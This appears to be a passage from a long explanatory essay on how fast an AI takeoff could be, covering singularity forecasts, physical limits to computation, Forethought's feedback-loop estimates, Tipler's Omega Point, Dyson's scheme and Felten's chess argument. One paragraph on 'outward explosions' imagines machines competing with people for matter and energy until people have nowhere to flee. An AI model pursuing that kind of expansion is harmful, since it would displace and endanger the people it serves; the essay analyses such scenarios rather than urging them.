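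The slowdown appears only in the future part of the curve. From the Renaissance onwards, the intervals between milestones on Modis's list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none is longer than the one before it. The curve matches the data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), but Modis warned in 2012 that a high correlation doesn't make one curve a good representation of another. He also concedes that milestones are only an approximate guide to complexity.

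Modis's forecasts have had mixed results. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he checked his 2002 prediction that change would soon slow down. An exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. Counting the machine learning breakthroughs of the 2010s as a milestone might change that result. Modis (2022) expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078, and thought the first might be a cluster that included AI. His 2026 list puts the AI milestone ten years earlier.

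Even if Modis is right about history, his milestones are too far apart to measure a takeoff. Between his milestones of 2023 and 2050, AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a week or in twenty years, and the curve would look the same.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity partly by the amount of machine intelligence he expects. In a Q&A on the website of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he sets the date at 2045 and predicts that the machine intelligence added that year will be a billion times as powerful as all the human minds of his own time combined. He also defines the singularity there as the point when technical progress becomes so fast that people without enhanced minds can't follow it.

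These tests could give different dates. People might lose track of progress when machines are only ten times as powerful as humanity, or might keep up with machines a billion times as powerful if most of the computing went into simulating the weather. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* raises a related objection. The number may make sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but it is unclear why a particular event would occur at that amount of hardware. It is also unclear why the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count.

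A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which take 30 years at one a year and 30 months at one a month. The date of the singularity therefore depends on both the forecast of growth and the choice of threshold. If machine intelligence doubled every year, setting the threshold at a millionfold increase instead of a billionfold one would bring the singularity forward by ten years without any change in what the machines did.

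On Kurzweil's timetable, the takeoff ends before the singularity. According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and in 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". By Bostrom's measure, this takeoff ends when superintelligence arrives, up to fifteen years before the event Kurzweil calls the singularity. Someone who heard only the date 2045 could easily expect the fastest change later than this timetable implies.

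### What the laws of physics allow

Physical laws set a minimum on the energy a computation needs, and they cap how fast matter can compute, how much information it can hold and how far a civilization can spread in a given time. In the table, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is temperature, h is Planck's constant, ħ is h/2π, c is the speed of light, m is mass, E is energy and R is the radius of a sphere around the computer.

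| Bound | What it limits | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Energy needed to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature |
| Bremermann | Rate of processing for a given mass | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for 1 kg |
| Lloyd | Rate of elementary operations for a given energy | 2E/πħ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein | Information inside a sphere | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | About 10⁴³ bits for 1 kg and a radius of 1 meter |
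| Speed of light | Volume within reach after time t | 4πc³t³/3 | A sphere with a radius of one light-year after one year |

Landauer's bound exists because erased information must move elsewhere, and if it moves into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. One joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. The bound applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid it.

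Bremermann's bound and the one associated with Seth Lloyd both come from quantum mechanics, which sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change into a clearly different state. Critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd used a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin to get a figure four times as high. He applied it to an imaginary "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change the total speed, because each processor would run more slowly.

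The ultimate laptop would be impractical. It would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. It would also overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's total output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd gives a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. He expected even that computer to have trouble getting data in and out.

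Other physicists have since argued for tighter limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives bounds for the ultimate laptop that are a thousand times lower than Lloyd's if the laptop performs many operations in parallel, and a billion times lower if it performs them one after another.

Bekenstein's bound limits memory, but a computer with little memory could still be very fast. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its history. Those numbers are finite but far too large to affect anything a laboratory might do this century.

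### How long it would take to reach the ceiling

Lloyd's ceiling for a kilogram of matter, the "ultimate laptop", is 115 to 119 doublings above a human brain. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ floating-point operations a second, so the laptop would be at least 5 × 10³⁴ times as fast.

The comparison is crude, partly because a floating-point operation takes many of the elementary steps in Lloyd's count. If it takes a thousand, the gap shrinks by ten doublings. Nobody has directly measured the brain's operations either, so researchers estimate them by counting neurons and synapses, by scaling up simulations of small parts of a brain, and by comparing speech-recognition software with the part of the brain that processes sound. A brain also weighs about 1.4 kilograms instead of one. Most importantly, a machine that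 performs 10³⁴ times as many operations isn't 10³⁴ times as intelligent in any sense that anyone has defined.

The count still helps test whether a higher ceiling takes longer to reach. The table starts from a brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second and compares Lloyd's two limits with an invented ceiling 15 doublings up. The first doubling always takes two years. In the last three columns, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, but two of those columns have a minimum doubling time.

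| Ceiling | Doublings | Every doubling takes 2 years | Halving with no minimum | Halving, no step under a year | Halving, no step under a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, about 33,000 brains | 15 | 30 years | Just under 4 years | 16 years | 4.7 years |
| Ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ | 80 | 160 years | Just under 4 years | 81 years | 10 years |
| Ultimate laptop, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 115 | 230 years | Just under 4 years | 116 years | 13 years |

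In the series with no minimum, raising the ceiling by a hundred doublings adds only about an hour. The last of the 115 doublings takes about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds, during which light would travel less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. No machine could design and build its successor in that time, so this column does not describe a possible history.

The length of the minimum step affects takeoff time much more than the exact ceiling does. If the ceiling is the ultimate laptop, shortening the minimum step from a year to a month saves 103 years. Lowering the ceiling from the ultimate laptop to ordinary matter, with a one-month minimum step, saves three years.

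A ceiling can still affect speed in two ways. If the ceiling were below superintelligence, there would be no takeoff. A high ceiling also gives accelerating progress more room to speed up before it has to slow down, so the fastest year could be much faster. But defining the singularity as arrival at the ceiling has the odd result that, all else equal, the singularity comes sooner if machines can improve less.

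### Limits on software, chips and factories

Progress could slow long before it came near Lloyd's figures. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, depending on the measure of chip performance, Moore's law has either stalled or will soon reach physical limits. A comment on *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives long-distance communication as an example of a technology with little room left to improve. Signals have traveled around the Earth at about the speed of light for many decades, so no new technology can increase their speed as much as the telegraph did over ships.

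Forethought has published estimates of how much room AI has left to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that produce more chips. The paper measures the remaining room in "effective compute", which counts a tenfold gain in software efficiency as equivalent to ten times as much computing power. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

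| Loop | Main delay in each round | Room left | Chance that the loop alone keeps speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for improvements after training | 12 or 13 factors of ten | About 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and about a year to print as many chips as already exist | 6 factors of ten | About 65 percent |
| Chip production | Years to build a chip factory | 5 factors of ten on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy | About 80 percent |

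The loop with the shortest delay also has the lowest chance of sustaining itself. All three loops together have about a 90 percent chance of producing accelerating progress, but the resulting explosion would probably be the least sudden. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough.

The room in each row comes from a chain of assumptions that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set out in a research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* For software, they compare training an AI with a human lifetime of learning, which they put at 10²⁴ operations. They guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, matching the efficiency of human learning would save five factors of ten. They add another 4 to 12 because people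 spend little of their lives in focused study, and because evolution had to design brains by blind search and within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17, and the figure of 13 is the middle of that range.

The estimate for chip technology uses Landauer's bound. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least eight bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, so the gap is about six and a half factors of ten. Only about two of these are possible with the current type of chip, and the rest would require a different technology.

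The estimate for chip production starts with energy. AI chips were using perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or about five factors of ten. Capturing everything the sun emits would add another nine factors of ten.

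These estimates don't include a timescale. Twelve tenfold increases in effective compute would take twelve years at the recent pace, which Davidson and colleagues put at one per year. At the theoretical maximum they give, a doubling every day, the same growth would take about forty days. As evidence that such a pace is physically possible, they point out that two fruit flies, each with a brain, could become about 200 in eight days. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that a factory for general-purpose chips might need longer.

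They find three scenarios plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to keep accelerating on their own, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded chip production. In the bumpy scenario, better software brings a sudden thousandfold gain, then progress stalls until better chips and new factories are ready. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over a period of months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and chip production.

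All three scenarios allow for at least 23 factors of ten in total, so the height of the ceiling can't explain why they differ in speed. Even with that much room, Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months.

A single three-month training run can include many improvements, so efficiency can double more than once in that time. Using up twelve factors of ten would take twelve runs, or three years, if each run made AI ten times as efficient, but forty runs, or ten years, if each run only doubled its efficiency.

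### Is the brain already near the limit?

Chips may have much less room to improve than Landauer's bound suggests. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong in 2022 that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. If evolution got that close, engineers can't expect to do far better with the same kind of computing.

At first sight, his claim is inconsistent with the numbers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Hutter's estimate implies 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is 5 to 50 times Forethought's figure for chips in early 2025, but 60,000 to 600,000 times below Forethought's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹.

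Cannell replies that Landauer's bound is the wrong target. A reliable bit takes many times the minimum energy. Brains and chips also have to move bits, and both spend much of their energy sending signals along wires. He also thinks that one signal at a synapse is equivalent to many digital operations. If so, Hutter's count understates the brain's efficiency.

Yudkowsky objected that a nerve cell needs thousands of ions and neurotransmitter molecules to pass on one signal, and that it can't recover the energy it spends moving them. He found this very hard to reconcile with near-perfect efficiency. Other critics argued that Cannell's model overestimates how much energy a signal must lose in a wire. The dispute depends partly on what each side counts as a fair comparison, since a limit for small, warm, densely wired computers need not apply to one that signals with light instead of electricity.

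If Cannell is right, chips could become perhaps 5 to 50 times as efficient as they were in early 2025, instead of several million times. That would remove most of the room for improvement in Forethought's chip technology loop. People could still build more chips, and a data center that draws 20 megawatts uses as much power as a million brains. Machines could also think faster than humans by using more power. Cannell's argument doesn't settle how much learning algorithms could improve, because a brain that uses little energy per operation might still need more experience than necessary to learn a language.

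### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter describes two ways computing power can grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer until it turns into "computronium", his word for the best possible computer per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers of constant efficiency until they have used all the suitable matter within reach, whether that means the Earth, the galaxy or the accessible universe. Hutter notes that technology currently grows in both ways, since computers are becoming faster and more numerous.

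The speed of light limits a takeoff that spreads through space much more than one that stays on Earth. A civilization that expands in every direction at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional to t³, so each doubling takes at least 26 percent of the time that has already passed. The next doubling takes at least 26 years after a century of expansion, and at least 260 years after a thousand. Exponential growth through space therefore cannot continue indefinitely. But light crosses the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, so this limit would hardly slow a takeoff that stayed on the planet.

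Limits on labor and machinery would slow growth sooner. *The Industrial Explosion*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how physical production might grow after AI surpasses people at mental work. At first, AI would direct human workers and make each of them far more productive. That could happen quickly, but there is a limit to how productive people can be, so further growth would need robots.

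The two kinds of explosion would look different to people who took no part in them. In an inward explosion, a society of software minds would soon live too fast for anyone outside to follow. People might record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their instruments could detect little more than heat. In an outward explosion, the machines would compete with people for matter and energy. People could try to flee, but they would have nowhere to go if the expansion approached the speed of light.

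Hutter also separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a virtual world and everyone in it sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing except that the outside world had slowed down. They might live through a thousand years in one of our days without becoming more intelligent. This would be an extremely fast takeoff if measured only by computing power, even though a takeoff in intelligence would not have started.

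Intelligence may have its own upper limit, far below the physical limit on computing. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so a supercomputer can play no better than a child who has learned it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute force would take an impractical amount of computing. Hutter measures general intelligence by average success across all computable environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, although no computer can run it exactly.

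Whether intelligence "explodes" on the way to such a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a program's score I rises steadily until it reaches 1, the transformed score 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite, although the program has only gone from nearly perfect play to perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible. He doubts that people are already near the top of his scale for general intelligence, but says he can't rule it out. If they are, machines could become vastly faster than people, but people could still understand the machines' actions by replaying them slowly enough.

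## How does the singularity differ from accounts of infinite computation?

Accounts of infinite computation are about how many calculations could ever take place, while most definitions of the technological singularity are about machines that people might build in the coming decades. The closest link is Sandberg's "infinite progress" meaning of the singularity, which he tentatively connects with the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler. But Tipler's Omega Point would come at the end of the universe, billions of years after any takeoff.

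### The Omega Point

Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, summarizes a theory from his 1994 book. The theory assumes a closed universe, which has a finite volume but no edge, so a beam of light that travels far enough returns to its starting point. It eventually stops expanding, shrinks and ends in a Big Crunch, when its size reaches zero.

Life then needs unlimited energy. In a closed universe, the negative energy of gravity exactly cancels the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy rises without limit. Life can use that energy only if some places or directions are hotter than others, because an engine runs on a difference in temperature. An uneven collapse provides this difference, because radiation gets hotter along a shrinking axis and cooler along a stretching one.

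Life must also be able to communicate across the whole universe. In an ordinary collapse, event horizons would form, and regions on opposite sides of a horizon could not exchange signals before the end. Tipler proposes that life would steer the collapse so that light could circle the universe first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. Every region could then keep exchanging information with every other. The Omega Point is the final state of a universe that ends without event horizons.

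*Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, a paper that Tipler wrote with colleagues, contains a simpler model in which light can do this. If R is the radius of the universe and c is the speed of light, the angle that light covers on its way around is

angle = c ∫ dt/R(t)

In the model, R is proportional to the time left before the end. The integral is then a logarithm that grows without limit, and each trip around the universe takes the same fraction of the remaining time. If that fraction is a half and one year is left, the trips take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so infinitely many fit into the year. This behavior is unusual, and the model needs a substance with negative pressure to produce it. If ordinary matter filled the universe instead, light would get only halfway around between the start of the collapse and the end.

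Tipler's theory therefore requires a closed universe that collapses without event horizons. The energy supply, the number of operations and the amount of stored information must all grow without limit. Life must also survive the rising temperature and keep steering the collapse until the end.

Tipler claims that the laws of physics guarantee all of this. His argument begins with unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe fixes its past as well as its future. He argues that black holes would break this rule if they evaporated completely, so the universe must collapse before they can. He adds that event horizons can't form during the collapse, because the Bekenstein bound on information would then force the universe's entropy to zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, he acknowledges that almost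 no starting conditions lead to a collapse without horizons, and that eliminating them would take infinitely many separate adjustments. He concludes that intelligent life must be there to make those adjustments.

Many physicists reject the first step. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference that he and many others did not accept that the complete evaporation of black holes would violate unitarity. If they are right, black holes give no reason to expect the universe to collapse. The last step is also weak, because an outcome that is almost impossible without life may not happen.

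The steering would be extremely difficult too. In a mailing list post, *Re: Omega Point theory and time quanta*, Finney (2004) compares it to controlling the weather through small, well-chosen pushes. The collapse is chaotic, so small pushes could have large effects, but a single mistake would end any chance of infinite computation. Each correction would also have to be faster and more accurate than the last. Finney adds that life on one side of the universe could not communicate with life on the other. In Tipler's account, steering would solve that problem, but it would have to begin before the two sides could coordinate it.

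### Accelerating expansion and quantum gravity

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats this as evidence against the Omega Point. Tipler agrees that if the acceleration continues forever, life will die out and his theory is false, but he replies that life will stop the acceleration.

Tipler's mechanism involves the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The field's energy acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, which would pull the universe together. Tipler assumes that nature also has a positive constant that exactly cancels this when the field is in its lowest energy state. He thinks the excess of matter over antimatter keeps the field slightly above that state, and the part left uncancelled causes the universe's expansion to accelerate. If our descendants converted enough matter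 into energy, the acceleration would stop and gravity could pull the universe back together. They would have a motive to do this, because his process would release all of the matter's mass as energy, while fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent.

But our descendants could not reach matter more than about 10 billion light-years away, and Tipler says the matter has to disappear everywhere. He therefore concludes that other civilizations must exist, about one in each region of that size, and that all of them will make the matter in their regions disappear. He has no observations of these civilizations or of the process they would use, and infers both from his claim that life must survive. He did propose a test of the underlying physics. If he is right, the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang should pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary thermal radiation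 of the same temperature.

The universe might still collapse for some other reason. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that the universe's fate depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of its accelerating expansion, and that dark energy may change over time. But in most of the models the paper considers, life eventually dies out.

Quantum gravity is a more basic problem, because Tipler's collapse relies on general relativity at energies where physicists expect that theory to fail. In the example above, with one year left and each trip taking half the remaining time, less than the Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) remains after 169 trips. No tested theory describes intervals that short, so the case for an infinite number of trips depends on unknown physics. If time has a smallest unit, the number is finite. Finney quotes the physicist John Baez, who says that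 nobody knows whether it does.

George Ellis and David Coule made a narrower version of this objection. They argued that the Bekenstein bound allows less and less information as the universe shrinks, and none at the end. In *Genesis*, Tipler replies that this form of the bound would violate the second law of thermodynamics at an energy of 5 × 10⁴ GeV. That is far below the Planck energy of 10¹⁹ GeV, so he thinks familiar physics should still apply. If he is right, Ellis and Coule used the wrong form of the bound. But that wouldn't show that computers could work above 10¹⁹ GeV, where all but a finite number of the operations would have to take place.

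### A singularity with nothing after it

Whether the Omega Point would ever arrive depends on how time is measured. Proper time is what an ordinary clock would show if it could survive the collapse. Tipler prefers "experiential time", which counts the experiences of living things. Sandberg notes that the universe reaches its final singularity in finite proper time but not in finite subjective time, and that there is no "after".

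People who talk about a technological singularity usually care about what comes after it. The inhabitants of Tipler's universe would never experience anything after the Omega Point, because they would always have infinitely many experiences left before it. They would also have to be superhuman already to steer a universe, so the theory assumes that a takeoff has happened but does not specify how long it took.

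### Dyson's endless thought

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, looked for a way to make infinite thought possible in an open universe, which expands and cools forever. Cooling helps because processing a bit of information takes energy proportional to temperature. *Universe creation on a computer* uses this relation to explain why a finite amount of energy might be enough for infinitely many operations in a cooling universe, while a collapsing one would need infinite energy.

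The physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that life depends on structure and could move to any suitable material. He also assumed that a living thing copied at half the temperature would think half as fast but feel no different. Its subjective time is therefore proportional to ∫T dt, where T is its temperature. It uses energy at a rate proportional to T², because at lower temperatures it thinks more slowly and each thought takes less energy.

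The difficulty is waste heat. The most heat that a body can radiate falls as T³, which is faster than the heat it produces, so a creature that never rests can't cool below a certain temperature. Dyson's solution was hibernation. If life is active for a fraction of the time proportional to T and radiates heat all the time, then

subjective time ∝ ∫T² dt

energy used ∝ ∫T³ dt

If T falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe, subjective time is infinite when p is at most 1/2, and the energy used is finite when p is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8. By his estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity could then think forever on less energy than the sun emits in a day.

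Dyson's future contains infinite computation, but it would accumulate extremely slowly and at an ever-decreasing rate. With p = 3/8, total subjective time grows as t^(1/4), so the universe has to become sixteen times as old for life's total experience to double. By then, life would be having experiences at an eighth of the initial rate.

Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the scheme can't work. If a cosmological constant drives the acceleration, space has a minimum temperature, and life can't cool below it without spending energy on refrigeration. The scheme needs temperatures that fall towards zero, so life in such a universe can do only a finite amount of thinking.

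Krauss and Starkman think Dyson's plan would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Computers that erased nothing might avoid producing heat, but a civilization with finite memory must erase old information to record anything new. They also argue that a finite system has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can no longer change state, so it can no longer compute. Even with these limits, they calculate that life could in principle last more than 10⁵⁰ years, unless something else, such as the decay of matter, ended it sooner.

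Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that Krauss and Starkman were right about digital life but that analog life might survive. His example was an intelligent cloud of dust grains held together by electric and magnetic forces. If the cloud expanded as it cooled, the number of quantum states available to each grain would keep growing, and no fixed energy gap would stop the cloud from thinking. This is a reasonable answer to the argument about energy gaps, but it doesn't address the minimum temperature, so Dyson's cloud still needs a universe whose acceleration eventually ends.

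### Zeno machines

A Zeno machine performs its first operation in one second and each later operation in half the time of the one before, so it completes infinitely many operations in two seconds. The times in Yudkowsky's 1996 series add up in the same way, but each step in his series produces a faster computer, which requires research. A Zeno machine could run the same simple program throughout, such as one that counts upwards.

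Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken on their own, allow infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics as a whole raises severe barriers to it. A Zeno machine would need operations with no minimum duration, parts with no minimum size and an unlimited supply of energy. By the 60th operation, light could cross only the width of a few atoms before the next operation began, so the working parts would have to be at least that close together. By the 170th, the machine would need the energy in more than a kilogram of matter to stay within Lloyd's limit, and twice as much for each further operation.

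In a 2001 mailing-list post, Sandberg wrote that if computing could speed up without limit while signals traveled no faster than light, the minds in a society would have to keep shrinking so that their own parts could stay in contact. The minds would lose contact with one another, much as a collapsing gas cloud breaks into separate clumps. He expected physical limits to prevent this, and called it "handwaving" to claim that a sufficiently advanced intelligence could get around them.

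Even an ideal Zeno machine might not give an answer. Suppose it turns a lamp on with one operation and off with the next. There is no last operation, so its instructions don't determine whether the lamp is on after two seconds.

### Hypercomputation in unusual spacetimes

Hypercomputation means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known such problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever finish. If a program does finish, running it will eventually show that, but if it doesn't, you could wait forever without finding out.

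In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer could run for an infinite time by its own clock, while an observer would take only a finite time to reach a point whose past contains the computer's whole history. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) emphasizes that the extra power comes from the shape of spacetime, not from a faster machine.

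*Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes how a computer orbiting a rotating black hole could test Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The computer checks the even numbers one at a time and sends a signal only if it finds a counterexample. An observer falls into the black hole and crosses an inner horizon without hitting the singularity. If no signal has arrived by then, the conjecture is true. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* explains that the same method would solve the halting problem.

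The method needs a rotating black hole whose interior matches the ideal solution of Einstein's equations. Such a spacetime isn't globally hyperbolic, so complete knowledge of the universe at one time would not determine everything that happens later. Many physicists suspect that this can't happen in nature, an idea called strong cosmic censorship. The observer would also meet incoming radiation compressed to enormous energies, and *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* cites a paper on whether this "blue sheet" would burn up everything it touched. The computer would have to outlast the stars and have unlimited memory and energy, so Krauss and Starkman's argument about finite resources also applies to it.

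Another proposal relies on continuous quantities. Dyson cites a theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that a wave can focus on a point in a way that no digital computer could calculate its strength there, although an analog device could measure it. The measurement would require a perfectly smooth classical field and unlimited precision.

### Comparison with the threshold and limit definitions

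"Ordinary clocks" in the table means clocks that run alongside the people or machines concerned.

| Account | What grows | By which clock | Infinite? | Superhuman minds needed? | What it implies about takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold definition | Machine or human intelligence, until it passes today's human level | Ordinary clocks | No | Yes, by definition | Nothing |
| Limit definition | Technology or computing, up to a peak or ceiling | Ordinary clocks | No | No | Nothing without a growth rate |
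| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field | Ordinary clocks | Yes, at a finite date | No | Growth eventually passes every finite rate, but it may start slowly |
| Omega Point | Operations and stored information | Subjective time; ordinary clocks show a finite time | Yes, but no inhabitant reaches the end | Yes, to steer the collapse | Nothing; any takeoff is long past |
| Dyson's endless thought | Total experience | Infinite on both clocks | Yes | No | Nothing; thought keeps slowing down |
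| Zeno machine | Operations completed | Ordinary clocks, which show a finite time | Yes | No, though building one might need them | Nothing |
| Malament–Hogarth computer | Operations completed | Infinite for the computer, finite for the observer | Yes | No, though building one might need them | Nothing |

Someone could accept all four accounts of infinite computation and still expect AI to take a century to go from human level to superintelligence.

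### Why infinite computation is not infinite intelligence

A computer that switches one bit on and off forever performs infinitely many operations and never becomes more intelligent. A machine with three bits has eight possible states, and one with a trillion bits also has a finite number, so either must eventually repeat itself if it runs a fixed program forever without new input. Krauss and Starkman argue similarly that even if Dyson's civilization could perform infinitely many computations, only a finite number of them would be different.

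Hutter distinguishes between speed and intelligence. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time. A rapid increase in computing resources is a speed explosion, and an infinite one is a speed singularity. A rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level is an intelligence explosion, and it would be an intelligence singularity only if intelligence became infinite in finite time. By these definitions, a Zeno machine would be a speed singularity even if nothing became more intelligent.

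In Hutter's virtual world, thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they sped up hyperbolically, the inhabitants' endless future would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to them to slow to a stop. Outsiders might not recognize the activity inside as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise. Computing power would become infinite, but nobody inside or outside would witness an intelligence explosion.

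The effect on intelligence also depends on what speeds up. If only the thinkers do, they can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but the wait for new information feels longer to them. A scientist who thinks a thousand times as fast as we do would experience a one-day experiment as lasting almost three years. If the extra computing goes into a larger population instead, no individual becomes faster. A society might be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

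If intelligence has a maximum, infinite computation can't raise it past that point. A perfect tic-tac-toe player would gain nothing from more computing. A chess program would gain a great deal, because it could follow every line to the end of the game, but it could not improve on perfect play. On Hutter's general scale, a machine with infinite computing power could match AIXI's top score but not exceed it. Hutter adds that in a society of near-perfect competitors, a tiny advantage might decide who survived.

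Hutter's rescaled chess score, 1/(1 − I), turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the maximum score of 1 into infinity. Conversely, if X grows to infinity, X/(1 + X) never rises above 1. So a graph that reaches infinity is not evidence of infinite intelligence unless there is a reason to prefer its scale. Suppose I is the share of games a program plays without a mistake. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games it plays for each game with a mistake, and an infinite score means only that the program never makes a mistake at chess.

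## Does ruling out infinite growth rule out a fast takeoff?

Ruling out infinite growth does not rule out a fast takeoff, because a takeoff could still happen at any finite speed. People who think otherwise usually reason that no real quantity can become infinite, so there will be no singularity, and therefore no fast takeoff. This argument uses "singularity" in two senses. The first step works only if the word means a quantity becoming infinite, and the second only if it means a rapid rise in machine intelligence.

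Suppose a human-level machine doubles its abilities every six hours and stops after ten doublings. After two and a half days, it is about a thousand times as capable as when it started. Its exponential growth was finite at every moment and ended at a ceiling, but this is still a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

### Felten's argument from chess

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, one of a series of blog posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. The doubling time of machine intelligence would have to shrink to zero, and he thought that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. He added that even faster-than-exponential growth can remain finite forever.

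Felten began his second post for Princeton CITP by saying that he had ruled out faster-than-exponential growth, which left exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. But he had argued only against growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. His only objection to faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite was that it is rare. The doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil expects stays finite, yet it can stay ahead of hyperbolic growth for almost the whole period before the hyperbola becomes infinite.

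He gave a separate argument about diminishing returns and did not claim that ruling out infinite growth rules out a fast takeoff. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1 percent a year. Even Moore's law, which by his count multiplied computing power about ten billion times in fifty years, changed society gradually. People don't value computing power for its own sake, and turning it into better health or better decisions is hard.

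His main evidence comes from chess. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent in their games. The ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computer power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. At that rate, each year's best program would be expected to score about 57 percent against the previous year's best.

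Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If I is a machine's intelligence and design ability rises only with its logarithm, then

I′ ∝ log I

and after a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The table compares this rule with three others. Each machine starts at 10 and initially gains one point a year.

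| Rate of improvement | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90 | 990 |
| Proportional to log I | 55 | 395 |
| Proportional to I (exponential) | 23 | 46 |
| Proportional to I² (hyperbolic) | 9 | 9.9 |

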